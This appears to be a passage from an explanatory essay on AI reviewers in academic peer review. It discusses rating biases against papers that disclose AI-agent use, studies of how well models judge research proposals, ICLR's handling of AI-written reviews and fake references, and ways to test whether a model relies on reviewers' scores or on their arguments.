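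Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers with the best ratings from a single AI reviewer. They switched one accepted paper at a time to the statement about the AI agent. Because an AI reviewer may rate the same paper differently the second time, they subtracted the rejections that a repeat review alone would have caused.

| AI reviewer | Average fall in rating (0–10 scale) | Extra rejections among accepted papers (percentage points) |
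|---|---|---|
| Jev, average of its probabilities | 0.44 | 77 |
| Jev, most likely rating | 0.11 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, rating alone | 0.48 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, after writing a review | 0.32 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating alone | 0.19 | 18 |

Jev is a decision model, so it gives a probability for each of the six possible ratings. The first two rows use the same probabilities. In the first row, the rating is the average of the six options weighted by their probabilities. In the second, it is the most probable option, so a small shift in the probabilities usually doesn't change it. The average took 111 different values, and many accepted papers were only just above the cut-off. The new statement lowered the average for 144 of the 150 papers, and a fall of less than half a point was enough to reject most of the accepted papers.

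Argon's rating fell slightly more, but it gave whole ratings and changed them for fewer papers, so it caused far fewer extra rejections.

Jev averages over its own probabilities, not over several reviewers, but a conference mean could have the same problem. Hundreds of papers may share a mean of exactly 5.5. If organisers added a fractional AI rating as a fifth score, it would break those ties, and a paper could drop below many others because its AI rating fell by 0.44, which lowers the mean by only 0.09. The effect would be smaller if every paper disclosed the same thing and lost the same number of points, since their order would stay the same. The simulation covers only the case where one author discloses and the others don't.

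The choice of AI reviewer can matter more than any such bias. With no AI use disclosed, Jev's most likely rating averaged 8.43 and Claude Haiku 5.5's averaged 3.95. In the running example, a fifth rating of 8 would raise the mean from 5.75 to 6.2, while a 4 would lower it to 5.4. The models also ranked papers differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, so adjusting for one model's higher ratings would solve only part of the problem.

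### Why a model has reason to defer

If a model is a poor judge of research, it should give a lot of weight to the human scores. The best evidence on how well models judge research concerns proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave AI models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. The paper estimated that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Most models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

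Taken at face value, these figures justify a lot of deference. A verdict that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, while one that is right 77% of the time multiplies them by 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.3. The model should therefore side with a single researcher who disagrees with it, and even more so with several. A persuader facing such a model should try to change the human scores, because arguing the merits with the model would at best change an opinion that deserves little weight.

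This comparison calls for caution. Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which one researcher felt strongly and had given scores at least two points apart. Before that selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Talking in pairs didn't raise agreement overall, but among judgments that researchers felt strongly about, agreement with colleagues outside the pair rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. So human opinions on such proposals are also fairly unreliable, except perhaps the confident ones.

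The models also made some avoidable mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which fits that objection.

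Models may be much better at checking a finished paper than at guessing which proposal experts will like. Leysen and colleagues would use AI reviewers mainly to check claims, reproduce results and find wrong references, and would leave people to judge novelty and importance. For the disputed proof in the running example, that means asking the model whether the step holds, but not for a rating.

### Machine-written reviews at ICLR 2026

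ICLR had to decide in 2026 how much to trust reviews that people had apparently delegated to AI. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported an outside estimate that 21% of the conference's reviews were written entirely by AI and that more than half showed signs of AI use.

ICLR (2025) required reviewers to disclose any use of AI and held them responsible for whatever they posted. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. Authors who received such a review could send the evidence confidentially to the area chair.

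ICLR also ran two AI detectors on every review. It told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written, and asked them to treat this as one sign of quality when reporting poor reviews. It did not remove the flagged reviews automatically, because the detectors make mistakes and a reviewer might have used AI only to polish sound judgments. ICLR was stricter about invented references in submitted papers, because people can check whether a reference exists. At least three people looked at each suspect paper, and ICLR rejected the papers with confirmed fake references.

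ICML punished breaches of its own AI rules more severely. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with those papers had broken the rules.

When a review is flagged as AI-written, authors have a new way to discredit a low rating. The flag is good evidence that the reviewer may not have read the paper, which is a reason to distrust the rating. But an AI can find a real gap in a proof, so the chair should still have the objection checked, as with one from a reviewer who has a conflict of interest.

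Authors will rarely complain about a machine-written review that praises their paper, which could bias the average upwards. Sharma and colleagues found that fully AI-written reviews gave most papers similar ratings and were too lenient towards weak ones. If both 6s in the running example came from such reviews, the paper would have only two informative ratings, a 3 and an 8, and the mean of 5.75 would have much less support than it seemed to. A chair who checked only the 3 for signs of AI would miss this, so the chair should look at the flags on all four reviews before deciding which ratings to trust.

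### Showing the disagreement

A chair could get a map of where the reviewers disagree instead of a summary. *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) proposes one that separates two kinds of comment. An *assessment*, such as "the proof has a gap", concerns whether the paper supports its claims and meets the field's standards. A *calibration*, such as "the idea is simple but important", concerns how valuable the contribution is.

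This distinction would help a judge separate opinions worth averaging from claims worth checking. A chair who saw the comments sorted this way would notice that the running example has plenty of praise for its value but two unanswered doubts about its correctness.

Na and Kim had three AI models label 17,654 comments on 500 ICLR 2026 papers. All three agreed on the kind of comment 88.4% of the time. They all agreed much less often on finer points, such as whether a reviewer had backed a value judgment with evidence (37.8%). The proposed display would therefore show the original comment along with each model's vote. It would mark the label as contested if only two models agreed on the kind of comment, and as unresolved if all three differed. In Na and Kim's example, a paper receives scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The display marks one concern as backed by evidence and another as unresolved, and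 the chair can read both next to the authors' replies.

One weakness of the design is that the models could see the reviewers' scores and stated confidence while they labelled the comments. The results of Kapetanovic and colleagues are a reason to check whether the labels change when the scores are hidden. No one has tested whether the display leads chairs to better decisions. A chair short of time might count the labelled comments instead of reading them, and so rely on that count in place of an average score.

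### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to withhold the scores until a first reading is finished. This is easier with a model than with a person, because the organiser can delete the scores from the prompt and be sure that the model doesn't remember them. The model gives its recommendation, then gets the scores and may revise it, as in the blind first votes proposed for AI panels. The organiser would also have to remove phrases such as "I lean towards rejection", which give some scores away. The second reading matters because hiding the scores to the end would lose the gain in accuracy that Preiss and Yang found.

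A conference could also *summarise objections separately from praise*. The model would list every objection, name the reviewers who share it, and say whether the authors have answered it. In the running example, the list would show two reviewers next to the gap in the proof. However, a good paper with four conscientious reviewers could get a long list of minor complaints and look worse than a bad paper with lazy reviewers. Demanding faults can also mislead the model. The aggressive prompt in *SoundnessBench* made Llama-3.3-70B misjudge about a quarter of the strong proposals. Letting reviewers confirm or delete entries would help, but it would give them more work.

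Reporting the spread with the mean takes almost no effort. A chair who sees "5.75, from 3 to 8" instead of just "5.75" knows that somebody strongly disagrees. The chair still won't know the reason, and one who dislikes disagreement may just mark the paper down. The spread works best as a prompt to read the objection, so the two belong next to each other on the page.

The most informative test is to change the scores, keep the review text fixed, and see whether the model's recommendation changes. An organiser could run the model several times on each of 200 past papers. Two runs would use identical inputs, to measure how often the recommendation varies by chance. Another run would raise or lower some scores by one step. A final run would keep the original scores but delete the most serious objection from the reviews.

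Suppose, as an invented example, that a model changes its recommendation for 5% of papers when the reviews stay the same, 30% when the scores change and 8% when the objection is removed. The scores then account for about 25 percentage points and the objection for 3, so the model relies mainly on the scores. If the last two percentages were reversed, it would rely mainly on the reviewers' arguments. The test needs only old reviews and some computing time. The organiser should count changed recommendations as well as changes in the average rating, because the two measures differed sharply for Jev.

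The altered scores have to be believable, because a model that sees a scathing review with an 8 may react to the contradiction instead of the number. Small changes to the scores of lukewarm reviews therefore make the fairest test. For a model that writes summaries, the organiser would change only the displayed mean and compare which objections appear. The second reviewer's doubt about the proof should be in the summary whether the displayed mean is 4.75 or 6.75.
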